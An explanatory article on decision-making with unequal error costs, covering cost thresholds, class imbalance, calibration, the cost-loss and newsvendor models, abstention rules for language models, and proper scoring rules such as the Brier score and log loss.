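# Decisions with unequal error costs: probability forecasts and cost-weighted classifiers

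## Two ways to handle errors that cost different amounts

Many decisions depend on something uncertain, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will default or a card payment is fraudulent. Either acting or holding back can turn out to be a mistake, and often one mistake does far more harm than the other. Statistics and machine learning offer two main ways to account for this difference, which bring in the error costs at different stages.

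When a chest X-ray is read for pneumonia, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed case may lead to a sick patient's death. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) supposes that medical ethics make a miss 99 times as costly as a false alarm. A *false positive* is acting when the event does not occur, here treating a patient who has no pneumonia, and a *false negative* is failing to act when it does. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, so here it is 99. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out the full costs in a *cost matrix*, a table with one entry for each action under each outcome, including correct actions. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event occurs. For pneumonia, it was about 3 in 1,000 in the X-ray collection that Autor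 and colleagues used for training.

A computer model can give the doctor a *probability forecast*, a number such as 4 per cent for the chance that this patient has pneumonia, made without regard to what errors cost. Or it can be a *classifier*, which outputs a verdict of pneumonia or no pneumonia. Many classifiers combine a model that produces a score between 0 and 1 with a rule that converts the score into a verdict, usually with a cut-off at one half. The figure of 99 can be used either in training the model or in the rule applied to its output.

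### What training does with the number

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, a handful in a simple regression and millions in a neural network. To fit it, an engineer gathers X-rays with known diagnoses and picks a *training loss*, a rule that turns the model's output and the true diagnosis into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.3 if the patient has it and 0.1 if the patient is healthy. An algorithm then changes the adjustable numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average penalty over the training images, until the penalty stops falling by a useful amount.

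In *training with costs*, the engineer multiplies the loss function's penalty on every pneumonia image by 99 and leaves the penalties on healthy patients unchanged. The 10 per cent output on a sick patient then incurs a penalty of 228. Fitting the model with these penalties raises the pneumonia scores, so patients with a fairly small chance of the disease end up above the ordinary cut-off of one half. Copying pneumonia images or deleting images of healthy patients has a similar effect.

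*Deciding with costs* leaves the loss unchanged. The engineer fits the model to the data as they are, and the doctor then applies the cost ratio by treating every patient whose forecast exceeds a threshold (1 per cent, if the ratio is 99 and correct decisions cost nothing). If the hospital later changes the ratio to 50, it only has to move the threshold, whereas a model trained with the old ratio would need retraining or a correction to its scores.

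### Rare events and costly mistakes

Unequal costs are easy to confuse with *class imbalance*, which means a base rate far from one half. *Clearing the Confusion* (Matloff, 2020) gives a typical example, in which 492 of 284,807 card transactions (0.17 per cent) were fraudulent. These counts give the base rate, but even counting more transactions would not show how much a missed fraud costs the bank compared with a blocked honest payment.

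The two properties can occur separately. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and a doctor who can't tell them apart must treat all of them or none. A false alarm costs 1 unit.

| | A miss also costs 1 | A miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare disease** (20 of 1,000 are ill) | Treat nobody: 20. Treat everybody: 980. | Treat nobody: 1,980. Treat everybody: 980. |
| **Common disease** (500 of 1,000 are ill) | Treat nobody: 500. Treat everybody: 500. | Treat nobody: 49,500. Treat everybody: 500. |

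When a disease is rare and the error costs are equal, treating nobody is the better policy by a wide margin. Ling and Sheng point out that a classifier that always answers "no" is often right under these conditions, though engineers often take it as a sign that imbalance has spoiled the training. When the disease is common and the costs are unequal, there is no imbalance to correct, but a doctor who ignored the costs would make bad decisions.

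The same holds for classifiers that can tell cases apart to some degree. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) uses a data set in which 20 per cent of cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. One classifier always answers "no", so its accuracy, the share of right answers, is 80 per cent. Another catches 15 of every 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms per 100 cases, so its accuracy is only 65 per cent. Per 100 cases, the first classifier costs 180 units (20 misses at 9 each) and the second costs 75 (5 misses at 9 each, plus 30 false alarms at 1 each). If a miss cost the same as a false alarm, the first would cost less, 20 units against 35, although the classes would be just as imbalanced. Accuracy therefore fails in this example because the error costs are unequal.

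People often confuse class imbalance with unequal error costs, partly because the two so often occur together. Cancer is rare among the people screened for it, and missing it does great harm. Ling and Sheng give the further example of a passenger who carries a bomb onto a flight. The two also affect the total cost in the same way. A class's contribution to that total depends on its number of cases multiplied by the cost of each error on them, so doubling the base rate odds shifts the balance just as doubling the cost of a miss would. Maloof, in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, therefore treats them as different problems that similar techniques can address.

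Experts are often unable or unwilling to estimate the cost of a missed disease. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, describes a common workaround, which is to set the cost of an error on the common class to 1 and the cost of an error on the rare class to the ratio of the class sizes. This uses the base rate in place of a judgement about costs, and it is hard to tell from the resulting weight which of the two it reflects. In the X-ray example, if 1 per cent of patients in a collection have pneumonia, weighting the two classes to count equally gives a ratio of exactly 99 to 1. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their own weight could express costs, imbalance or both. In their training data, where the base rate was 0.3 per cent, the balancing weight would be about 332, which would match the hospital's costs only by chance.

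The influential 2002 paper on SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones, also grouped class imbalance with unequal error costs, calling accuracy inappropriate when data are "imbalanced and/or the costs of different errors vary markedly". Dominitz and Manski (2025) quote this sentence in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* and say they are perplexed that neither its authors nor later advocates of such methods explain why imbalance should be a problem.

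Their complaint is fair, but imbalance can accompany two real problems. The first is that the training data may have a different base rate from the population in which the model will be used, which Ling and Sheng accept needs correcting. The second is that there may be too few examples of the rare class to learn from, which *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) lists separately from the higher cost of a miss. This second problem depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the data. A bank with 492 recorded frauds may have enough even if they make up a tiny share of its data. A model would learn almost nothing from five sick and five healthy patients, even though the two classes are balanced.

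### Calibration and sharpness

A doctor who treats patients when the forecast probability is above 1 per cent relies on the forecasts being *calibrated*, which means that the event occurs in a share p of the cases given a probability of p. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, attributes the practical value of probabilities to calibration, because the sum of calibrated forecasts gives the number of events to expect, though not which cases they will be.

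Take again the 1,000 patients of whom 20 are ill, and three sets of forecasts for them.

| Forecasts | Stated probability | Patients given it | Of these, ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Graded | 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| | 8% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Inflated | 10% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| | 40% | 200 | 16 | 8% |

The constant forecast gives every patient the base rate. It is calibrated, since 2 per cent of the patients given a 2 per cent forecast are ill, but it doesn't help distinguish one patient from another. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the weather forecasters' term, the climatological forecast, and call it perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions. That is slightly too harsh, because a doctor can still use the base rate to choose between treating everybody and treating nobody.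 With a cost ratio of 99, 2 per cent is above the threshold, so treating everybody is better. It costs 980, because every healthy patient is treated needlessly, while treating nobody costs 1,980.

The graded forecasts are calibrated too, and they separate the patients. A doctor with the same threshold now treats only the 200 at 8 per cent, which produces 184 false alarms and 4 misses, a total cost of 580. What the graded forecasts have and the constant one lacks is *sharpness*: they move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. *Parity Calibration* (2023) measures it by grouping cases according to their forecast, squaring the share of events in each group and averaging over all cases:

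sharpness = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · oₖ²

where nₖ is the number of cases in group k, oₖ the share of them in which the event occurs, and N the number of cases altogether. The constant forecast has the lowest possible value, the base rate squared, which is 0.0004. The graded forecasts reach 0.0013. A forecaster who gave 100 per cent to the 20 sick patients and 0 to everybody else would reach the maximum, 0.02, which is the base rate itself.

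The inflated forecasts divide the patients into the same two groups as the graded ones, and they are equally sharp by this formula, which uses the observed shares and not the stated numbers. However, they are badly calibrated. Together they imply 160 sick patients where there are 20, and since 10 and 40 per cent both lie above the threshold, a doctor who takes them at face value treats everybody, at a cost of 980 again. The forecasts contain the information that would have spared 800 people treatment, but the doctor cannot use it without first finding out what share of patients is actually sick at each stated number. Forecasters therefore want both sharpness and calibration. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) examines Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration.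 The two goals conflict somewhat, as Höltgen notes, since more informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.

### The dispute over where the costs belong

In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues for keeping the forecast separate from the decision. He argues that a classification is already a decision, because whoever builds the classifier has set the cost of each error, knowingly or not, and so "usurps the decision maker". Users have different costs, so a classification that suits one may be wrong for another. If the costs change, someone has to rebuild the classifier, but a probability remains usable. Harrell gives the example of a rain forecast. Carrying an umbrella is a slight nuisance, and he wants to decide for himself whether the chance of rain justifies it.

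Harrell argues that doctors don't need a classifier, even though they often say they must eventually decide yes or no. When the probability is middling, it may be best to order another test, or to start a drug at a low dose and reconsider later, and a yes-or-no classification hides these cases. A probability also gives the chance that a decision is wrong. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of disease and the doctor does not treat, there is a 10 per cent chance that this is a mistake. When a yes-or-no decision is necessary, Harrell thinks it should be made at the bedside, when the costs are known. He makes an exception for tasks with almost no randomness in the outcome, such as reading printed letters, where there is one right answer and few close calls. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), many deployed systems already follow the approach he recommends by passing a predicted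 probability to a cost calculation, a triage threshold or a further risk model.

The opposing argument is that a model of limited ability should be most accurate where errors are most costly, and that this is possible only if the costs are present during training. A doctor who treats any patient whose risk is above 1 per cent needs to know whether the risk is 0.5 or 2 per cent, but not whether it is 40 or 70. An ordinary training loss counts errors in both ranges. If the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, training it without the costs may make it more accurate where no decision depends on it and less accurate near the threshold, and moving the threshold afterwards may not correct this. Autor and colleagues call the general idea the "aligned learning premise" and dispute it, based on experiments with X-rays and other images.

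Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, describe a longstanding disagreement between two camps. Their example is an IT team that would rather have some genuine e-mails flagged than let a phishing attack through. The team is a single user with a fairly settled preference, so Harrell's point about the variety of users has less force there than in a clinic. Finocchiaro and colleagues defend training with costs only under certain conditions, and they grant that forecasts made without costs can serve many decision-makers at once. They note that the two methods lead to the same decisions when data is unlimited and the choice of model is unrestricted, so the dispute applies only where those conditions don't hold.

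## Turning a probability into a decision

If a forecast gives a patient a 4 per cent chance of pneumonia, the doctor also needs to know the costs of the four possible results, which the cost matrix lists, to decide whether to treat the patient.

| | Event does not occur | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | cFP (false positive) | cTP (true positive) |
| **Do not act** | cTN (true negative) | cFN (false negative) |

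Let p be the forecast probability of the event. The *expected cost* of an action is its average cost over many cases with the same forecast:

cost of acting = p · cTP + (1 − p) · cFP

cost of not acting = p · cFN + (1 − p) · cTN

Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)(cFP − cTN) < p(cFN − cTP)

The left side is the extra cost of acting needlessly, multiplied by the chance that the event doesn't occur. The right side is the saving from acting when the event does occur, multiplied by the chance of that. As p rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so they are equal at just one probability, the *cost threshold*:

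p* = (cFP − cTN) / (cFP − cTN + cFN − cTP)

If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold reduces to cFP / (cFP + cFN). When a false negative costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. For the patient with a probability of 4 per cent, treatment has an expected cost of 0.96 and no treatment has an expected cost of 3.96, so the doctor should treat. At 0.5 per cent, the expected costs are 0.995 and 0.495, so the doctor should not treat.

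The threshold depends only on the costs, so the base rate does not appear in the formula. When a disease is rare, most patients have a low p and fewer of them cross the threshold, but the threshold stays the same. If the costs are equal, it is one half. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so their classifiers implicitly use this threshold. The paper also proves how to rebalance the training data so that a threshold of one half has the same effect as any other chosen threshold.

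### Which cost matrices make sense

The derivation assumes that a false positive costs more than a true negative and that a false negative costs more than a true positive. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If a vitamin helps healthy patients as well as sick ones, a "false positive" has a lower cost than a true negative, and the doctor should give the vitamin to everybody, whatever the forecast. When both conditions fail, a case Elkan leaves to the reader, the inequality reverses and the doctor should act when the probability is below the threshold. In that case, somebody has probably swapped the rows of the matrix.

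Many different cost matrices lead to the same decisions, because the four costs affect a decision only through one number, the threshold. Converting dollars into euros multiplies every entry by the same number, and a fixed consultation fee adds the same amount to every entry, but neither changes which action is cheaper. Ling and Sheng note that adding a constant to a single column doesn't change the decisions either, because it raises the cost of both actions equally.

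It is easy to fill in the cost matrix wrongly. Elkan's example is the matrix published with a well-known data set of German loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaults, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The published matrix measures costs from two baselines, since it counts the lost profit on a good customer as a cost of refusing but doesn't count that profit as a gain when the bank lends.

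Elkan tests the matrix by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first group, each of the four possible outcomes occurs once, so the bank earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. In the second, all four customers borrow and repay, and the bank gains 4. The true difference between the groups is 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

The mistake makes the accounts wrong but doesn't affect individual loan decisions. In cash terms, a refusal costs 0, a repaid loan costs −1 and a default costs 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 1/6, or 17 per cent. The published matrix gives the same threshold because it differs from the cash version only by a constant added to the column for good customers. The mistake matters when the bank compares groups with different numbers of good customers, as in Elkan's test, or when someone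 half-corrects it by counting the profit both as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing. In the half-corrected version, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29 per cent, and the bank lends to people it should turn down. Elkan recommends recording every gain and loss relative to the bank's position before the decision.

### Frost protection and medical treatment

Weather forecasters and doctors found this rule independently, as Flores and colleagues note. The forecasters' version is the *cost-loss model*, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. A user can pay C for protection against bad weather. Without protection, the user loses L if bad weather comes and nothing otherwise. The user should buy protection when the expected loss, p · L, exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L.

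Suppose a frost would cost each of two fruit growers 10,000 euros. The first can protect the trees for 500 euros a night, so C/L is 0.05. The second would pay 2,000 euros, so C/L is 0.20. If tonight's forecast gives a 12 per cent chance of frost, leaving the trees unprotected costs either grower 1,200 euros on average, so the first should protect them and the second should not. Over 100 nights with this forecast and 12 frosts, the first grower spends 50,000 euros on protection and avoids 120,000 in losses. The second would have to spend 200,000 to avoid the same losses. A single yes-or-no frost warning would lead one of them to the wrong decision.

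Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should often protect themselves against weather that probably won't come. Richardson also evaluates yes-or-no forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall. Users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2, including all those listed above, would have done just as well by acting on the base rate. Probabilities from the centre's ensemble, a set of many runs of the weather model, helped a much wider range of users.

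The model assumes that users can put a number on the loss. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that this is an idealisation when the loss includes human suffering, as when a governor must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city. The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense over time, which is wrong for a grower who would go bankrupt after one bad frost. Richardson replaces money with *utility*, the value the user places on each result. The grower then has a larger L and a lower threshold.

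In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer described a "therapeutic threshold" in 1975, a probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The three versions match term by term.

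| | Cost matrix | Grower | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of acting needlessly | cFP − cTN | C | H |
| Saving from acting when the event occurs | cFN − cTP | L − C | B |
| Threshold | extra cost / (extra cost + saving) | C / L | H / (H + B) |

The grower saves L − C rather than L because protection costs money on frosty nights too. For the grower with cheap protection, a frost costs 20 times as much as protection, so the threshold is 1/20. Using 20 as the cost ratio in the simple formula would give 1/21 instead.

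Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often can't apply the classic formula as it stands, because it requires the probability of disease to be independent of the harm the disease does. Consider a patient who has already had a blood clot in a vein. The "disease" here is a second clot, which is also the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80 per cent of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients. This patient's risk of a second clot is 5 per cent, and the patient minds a bleed as much as a clot. Treating 100 such patients would prevent 4 clots and cause 2 bleeds, so treatment is worthwhile. But a doctor who counts the 5 per cent risk as part of the benefit gets a threshold of 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.05), or 50 per cent. The same 5 per cent risk is below that threshold, so the doctor would withhold the drug.

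To avoid this double counting, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the underlying condition as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of a second clot, which is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5 per cent. The threshold doubles to 5 per cent for a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot. The general formula gives the same answer if the event is the second clot and the cost of a true positive includes both the risk of bleeding and the 20 per cent of clots that the drug fails to prevent. The correction therefore redefines the event without changing the rule.

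### Costs that differ from case to case

A bank that suspects fraud has more to lose on a large payment than on a small one. In Elkan's illustration, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, x dollars, and approving an honest one earns it 2 per cent of x. Refusing an honest payment costs 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. The general formula gives a threshold that depends on the amount:

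p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

| Payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

If a payment has a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent, the bank should approve it at 100 dollars and refuse it at 1,000, although it is very probably honest in both cases. The threshold for refusal falls as the amount grows, but never below about 2 per cent, because the bank also earns more from larger honest payments.

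A bank with a probability forecast can calculate a separate threshold for each payment. Training with one fixed weight on fraud would treat all payments as if they were the same size. An engineer could avoid this by weighting each training example by its own cost.

Sometimes both the outcome and the cost of a case are uncertain. When a bank decides whether to block a card that may be stolen, it doesn't know how much a thief would spend. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems where a model must estimate both the probability and the cost for each new case. The decision rule then uses the estimated cost in place of a known one.

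### More than two actions

The same comparison works for any number of actions: the decision-maker calculates the expected cost of each and picks the action with the lowest. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer give the doctor a third option, ordering a test before deciding. This creates two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. Both thresholds depend on the risks and reliability of the test and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

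Suppose a miss costs 99 and a false alarm 1, as before, and that a test costs 0.3. It detects 90 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones, and the doctor treats whoever tests positive. The expected costs are

withhold: 99p

test: 0.3 + 0.1 · 99p + 0.05(1 − p)

treat: 1 − p

Withholding treatment has the lowest expected cost below 0.4 per cent, testing between 0.4 and 6 per cent, and treating above 6 per cent. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the graded forecasts put 800 people at 0.5 per cent and 200 at 8 per cent. Treating only the 200 gave a total cost of 580 units. Also testing the 800 lowers the expected total to about 503. A classifier with a single cut-off at 1 per cent would have labelled all 800 "no pneumonia". This supports Harrell's point that a yes-or-no classification hides cases where it is best to find out more.

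A decision-maker can also abstain, for example by passing the case to a specialist. Suppose every wrong verdict costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Choosing the likelier class has an expected cost of 1 minus its probability, so abstaining is better when that probability is below 1 − c. This is *Chow's rule*, from 1970. With two classes and c at 0.2, a classifier should answer "no" when the probability of "yes" is below 0.2, answer "yes" when it is above 0.8, and abstain in between.

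When the two errors have different costs, the thresholds for abstaining become c / cFN and 1 − c / cFP. A doctor who can refer patients to an infallible specialist at a cost of 0.3 units should refer everyone whose probability of being sick is between 0.3 and 70 per cent. That range is far wider than the range for the test at the same cost, because the specialist never misses a sick patient.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use Chow's rule to argue for training with costs. If c is 0.2, the answer is "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether p is above 0.2 and whether it is above 0.8, which two classifiers trained with different costs can determine. Charoenphakdee and colleagues appeal to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited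 data should not solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one.

That is a reasonable argument when c is fixed, though a change in the specialist's fee would require retraining both classifiers. The proof also assumes both are optimal. Two real classifiers trained separately could contradict each other, with one placing a patient above 0.8 and the other placing the same patient below 0.2.

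### Telling a language model the penalty for a mistake

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give a confident wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns nothing, and a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it.

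They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. In the terms of the cost matrix, answering is the action and the event is that the answer is right. A false positive costs t / (1 − t) and a false negative forgoes 1 point, so the simple formula gives a threshold of exactly t.

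Other researchers write the scores differently without changing the rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer at a threshold of 0.85 earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is the same scheme multiplied by 0.15. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) measures the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 1 for an abstention and 1 / (1 − t) for an error. The shortfall for an abstention is therefore 1 − t times that for an error, and Chow's rule again gives a threshold of t.

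Kalai and colleagues state the threshold in the instructions because the right penalty depends on the application and the users. They suggest that one model may then be best at every threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, developers have to trade errors against unanswered questions, and no single model will suit everyone. The same argument supports using costs when making the decision, except that here the language model itself has to apply the threshold.

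Small models are bad at using a threshold to decide when to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding almost entirely to the wording rather than the threshold.

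The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Larger models do better, but still not well. Moon reports that in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

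Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by asking the model whether its answer was correct, recalibrating its estimate on questions with known answers and comparing the result with t. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat leaving the decision to the model. At 0.75, with an estimate recalibrated on one set of questions and used on another, it did worse, since the method depends on an accurate probability.

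Developers could instead train a model to obey whatever threshold the user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries this and describes an earlier attempt that failed. The researchers who made that attempt blamed the noise from training on the full range of thresholds at once. Others argue that one model has too little capacity to suit every penalty, and defenders of training with costs make a similar argument about simpler models. Moon cites an experiment that gives them some support, in which models that were each trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high.

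### Choosing a quantity

Many decisions are about how much of something to order or prepare. A forecaster can then give all users the same full probability distribution over the possible amounts, and each user can work out the probabilities they need from it. Palmer and Richardson, for example, consider users of rainfall forecasts who differ both in the amount of rain that would harm them and in their cost-loss ratio.

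The standard example is the *newsvendor problem*. A newspaper seller must choose the day's order before knowing the demand. Each copy short costs cu in lost profit and goodwill, and each copy left over costs co. The seller can treat every additional copy as a separate decision with its own false positive (the copy doesn't sell) and false negative (a customer wanted it and it wasn't there). An extra copy is worth ordering if its chance of selling exceeds co / (cu + co), which is the cost threshold again. The seller should therefore keep adding copies until the probability that demand is no greater than the order reaches

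cu / (cu + co)

This point in the distribution is a *quantile*. If a missed sale costs 4 and an unsold copy costs 1, the seller should order the 80 per cent quantile of demand.

Suppose demand will be 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 copies, with probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that demand is 40 or less and an 85 per cent chance that it is 50 or less, so the 80 per cent quantile is 50. The 45th copy has a 40 per cent chance of selling, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, and the 55th has only a 15 per cent chance. Choosing 50 copies also gives the lowest average cost.

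| Copies ordered | Average unsold | Average short | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 12.5 | 51 |
| 40 | 4 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 60 | 18.5 | 0 | 18.5 |

Average demand is 41.5 copies. A seller who ordered about that many would pay roughly 24.5 a day, half as much again as necessary.

To include the costs in training, an engineer uses the *pinball loss*, which penalises a forecast differently depending on whether it is too low or too high. For the 80 per cent quantile, the penalty is 0.8 for each copy the forecast is below demand and 0.2 for each copy it is above demand. These penalties are the seller's costs divided by 5, so a model that minimises this loss also minimises the seller's cost. The model outputs the order directly, in this case 50 copies.

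If the publisher starts refunding unsold copies or the profit on each sale changes, the seller needs a different quantile. The best order is the median, 40 copies, when an unsold copy costs as much as a missed sale, and 30 copies when it costs four times as much. The seller can read both orders from the distribution but can't work out either from the 80 per cent quantile of 50 alone, since another seller with the same 80 per cent quantile could have a median of 20. An engineer can train one model on many pinball losses, each for a different quantile, but the model's output then approximates the full distribution.

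## Scoring forecasts for users with different costs

The two fruit growers act on the same frost forecast at thresholds of 5 and 20 per cent, and an airline or a road crew would use other thresholds. A weather service can't choose between two forecasting models by adding up one grower's losses, because the model that saves that grower money may cost the other more. The service needs a score that takes many users into account. The Brier score and log loss, two of the oldest scores for probability forecasts, do this, although neither formula includes costs.

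### The cost to one user

A cost threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so every user's costs fit on a common scale. A user with threshold c counts c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative. If the forecast is q, the user acts when q is above c, and the *cost-weighted error* is

c, if the user acts and the event does not occur

1 − c, if the user does not act and the event occurs

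0, if the decision was right

For the doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent, a needless treatment counts 0.01 and a missed case 0.99, which are the earlier costs of 1 and 99 divided by 100. At a threshold of one half, each error counts 0.5, so the average cost is half the share of wrong answers. Accuracy therefore measures the cost to a user who minds both errors equally.

This error depends only on which side of c the forecast falls. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a 2022 user guide to scoring, likewise finds that only the boundary at c matters for yes-or-no classifiers. The doctor with the 1 per cent threshold would make the same decision for a patient at 2 per cent and a patient at 90 per cent, so the error at that threshold can't distinguish the two forecasts.

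### Averaging over all users

Suppose that the forecast is 0.3 and that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event doesn't occur, everyone with a threshold below 0.3 has acted needlessly and loses c. If it does occur, everyone with a threshold above 0.3 has failed to act and loses 1 − c. Integrating over the users gives the average loss in each case:

event does not occur: ∫ c dc from 0 to 0.3 = 0.3² / 2 = 0.045

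event occurs: ∫ (1 − c) dc from 0.3 to 1 = 0.7² / 2 = 0.245

Doubling these gives 0.09 and 0.49, the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). The *Brier score* is the mean of this squared difference over all cases, and lower is better. It is therefore twice the cost-weighted error averaged over all cases and all thresholds, with every threshold weighted equally. The factor of 2 doesn't affect which of two forecasts scores better.

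*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the same penalty that engineers commonly use in training. It comes from the same integrals if each threshold has a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)):

event does not occur: ∫ 1 / (1 − c) dc from 0 to 0.3 = −ln 0.7 = 0.357

event occurs: ∫ 1 / c dc from 0.3 to 1 = −ln 0.3 = 1.204

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of one half and 101 to a threshold of 1 per cent, and the weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. The thresholds from 1 to 10 per cent get as much weight in total as those from 50 to 92 per cent. Log loss also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that is certain and wrong, such as a forecast of 0 for an event that then occurs.

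Any suitably regular score that rewards honest probabilities is a weighted mixture of cost-weighted errors. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) credits this result to Schervish (1989) and to Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), while *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the result numerically for log loss in a simulated betting game. For each way of combining several forecasts, the weighted area between its cost curve and an ideal forecaster's matched the difference in log score to four decimal places.

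### Why honest forecasts score best

A score is a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The cost-weighted error at a single threshold is proper, because acting on the true probability always minimizes the user's expected cost. A mixture of such errors is proper for the same reason.

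If the true probability is 0.3 and the forecaster says 0.4, users with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 act when they shouldn't, and each loses c − 0.3 on average. Adding up these losses and doubling the result gives 0.01, which is how much the expected Brier score worsens, from 0.21 to 0.22. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper because they give some weight to every threshold, and any false report hurts users at some thresholds.

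Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 would therefore expect the same score from reporting 0.01 or 0.49. For this reason, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes the share of wrong answers as proper but not strictly proper.

In a limited sample, accuracy can favour the worse forecast. Harrell's *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* gives an example with 400 simulated people whose chance of an event depends strongly on both age and sex. A model that uses only age classifies more of them correctly than a model that uses both, although a likelihood test and AUROC both show that sex matters. This happens partly because accuracy depends only on which side of one half each forecast falls. Moving a forecast from just below one half to just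 above it changes the number of correct classifications by one, but moving it from 0.51 to 0.99 has no effect.

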